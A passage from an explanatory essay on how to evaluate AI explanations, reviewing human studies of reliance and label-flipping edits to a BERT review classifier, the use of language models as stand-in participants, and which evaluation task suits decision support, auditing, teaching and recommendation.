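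For 106 other participants, the researchers renamed the features "A" and "B", which left people with little basis for an opinion. They agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 participants who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues describe the higher agreement as over-reliance, but by their own argument, people without intuition do best to follow the model. The design also explains much of the lower figure, because half of the predictions went against what education would suggest, so people who ignored the AI and judged by education would have agreed with it half the time.

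The experiment shows that people respond differently to an explanation when they have intuitions about the task. Because the profiles were invented and the researchers measured agreement rather than accuracy, it doesn't show whether those intuitions lead to better decisions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't directly test their theorems.

### Changing the model's answer

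People may also understand part of a model without being able to predict its output. For example, someone may learn that the word "my" makes a classifier more likely to label a hotel review fake, but still be unable to weigh it against 100 other words. Arora and colleagues therefore added an editing task to their simulation study. Participants guessed whether a model would label a review genuine or fake, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its label or flip the label.

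The edits could not change the experience the review described, so participants could replace "My husband and I" with "We" but could not invent rude staff. The model's label and confidence updated as they typed. Each of the 173 participants completed 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. One test review followed every two practice reviews so that participants had less time to forget what they had learned. They saw explanations only in practice, after they had guessed.

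These results are for BERT, the more accurate of the two models. The linear student in the table is a simpler model that the researchers trained to imitate BERT's labels. It matched those labels on 88.2% of a separate set of reviews.

| Explanation in practice rounds | Correct guesses of BERT's label | Test reviews flipped to the other label | Average fall in confidence at test |
|---|---|---|---|
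| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME highlights | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Highlights from the linear student | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| The same, with the student's top 20 words for each class | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, but the editing scores differed widely. Participants who had seen the word lists flipped about two and a half times as many test reviews as those with no explanation, the only clear gain at test. The estimated gain from the student's highlights alone had a margin of error that included zero. Integrated gradients, which scores each word's influence from the model's internal calculations, helped people flip more reviews during practice but not at test.

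The editing task brings back the open-ended form of counterfactual simulation. Participants have to edit the input so that the model's answer changes, so guessing that the model is right doesn't help them. Running the model on each edited input shows immediately whether the edit worked.

People can still succeed with little understanding of the model. The lists contained only 40 words, and participants who had seen them used these words in about 18% of their insertions during the test. They may have memorised some words that influence the model without learning how it weighs a whole review. That may be enough for someone who wants to find or exploit a model's weak points.

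### Language models in place of participants

Arora and colleagues' study cost about $4,000. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model as the participant and tested 24,560 combinations of models, data and explanations for about $7. The language model read a description of the task, studied examples of another model's predictions, with or without explanations, and then predicted that model's output for new cases. *ConSim* states that such tests "do not replace studies with real humans" and should help researchers decide which human studies are worth running.

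*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, found a serious problem. The language models still scored above 70% on several sets of texts when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, without examples or explanations.

Because the test cases were balanced, always naming the true class would have scored only 50%. To reach 70%, a stand-in also had to match at least 40% of the other model's mistakes. Language models apparently tend to misclassify the same texts as the models they are predicting, so even with balanced cases, a stand-in can score well by trying to name the true class. Explanations raised scores only slightly for three of the four stand-ins, and explicitly telling them to imitate the other model generally lowered their scores.

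Replacing class names with labels such as "Class_0" also rewarded explanations for revealing the names. A deliberately useless explanation that only revealed which real class each label stood for, such as "surgeon", scored higher than every genuine method in the comparison. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control, using more cases that the explained model gets wrong, and choosing tasks that the stand-ins can't easily solve without an explanation. Their stand-ins had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make better use of explanations.

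People and language models can also benefit very differently from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct answers in 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. When language models predicted the answers of GPT-4 and two other models, a stronger predictor gained about 15 points from explanations and a weaker one about 31. These predictors could decline to guess, so some of the improvement may come from attempting more questions. On the items that people also answered, one language model matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

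Researchers still use the shortcut. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) estimates how useful explanations are to people from a model's simulation scores, citing earlier evidence that the two are correlated. Given the results above, researchers should check that correlation for each new task and stand-in.

The shortcut would probably cause even bigger problems in a true-class task, because a stand-in that scored 100% without an explanation would leave nothing for the explanation to improve. On one set of film reviews, Poché and colleagues' stand-ins gave the true class almost every time, even though they were asked to predict another model's output. People who judged hotel reviews without help were right only 51% of the time, which left much for an explanation to improve. Researchers could look for a stand-in that is as accurate as people, but it might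 make different mistakes and need different help.

If the stand-in sees the model's answer as advice, it also has to accept and reject advice as people do. Wang and Hu (2026) tested this in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, using an earlier experiment in which 50 people read the beginning of an AI's answer, worded with varying degrees of certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

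The best stand-in's rate of reliance differed from the human rate by an average of 22.5 points across 15 combinations of subject and wording. Using the human average for every combination would have given an error of 27.2 points, only slightly worse. When an answer about college mathematics began hesitantly, people relied on it 14.6% of the time, while one stand-in did so 83.3% of the time and another never did. The experiment involved no explanations, and newer models may come closer to human behaviour. But most effects in human studies are only a few points, which would be too small to detect with errors of this size.

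Comparing simulated users with and without an explanation does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) describes how simulated users who start with the same persona can drift apart when they see different versions of a system. A difference between the groups may then mean either that the explanation helped or that the language model began to imitate a different kind of person. Adding more detail to the personas can reduce the drift.

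### Matching the task to the purpose

For decision support, the main measure should be a true-class task in which all participants see the model's advice but only some see the explanation. Participants should have the same knowledge as the intended users, because people without it may be unable to use the explanation. If the explanation makes no difference, a follow-up simulation task can show whether participants failed to understand the model, or understood it but had no use for that understanding.

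Simulation is a better fit for auditors, who need to know what a model will do, including when it is wrong. The test should include many of the model's errors and changes to the features that concern the auditor. To check a lending model for discrimination, for example, researchers could change only an applicant's sex and ask auditors to predict the new output. Average scores are not enough, because a few highly misleading explanations could hide the behaviour the auditor is looking for. An editing task suits audits that look for ways to manipulate a model. If a language model will do the auditing, researchers can test it directly, since it is no longer a stand-in for a human auditor.

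When an explanation is meant to teach, people will later have to do the task without it, so researchers should remove both the explanation and the model's label before testing how well people predict the true class. New kinds of cases, such as reviews of hotels in another city, make the test more informative. The explanation does not have to be faithful to any model, as long as what it teaches about the task is correct.

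When people use explanations to choose products, the relevant measure is how well they predict their own opinion of an item after trying it. A viewer can predict perfectly which films a recommender system will suggest and still not know which to watch. Simulation, or predicting the system's output, matters if the viewer wants to change the suggestions, for instance by working out which past ratings led to a run of unwanted horror films.
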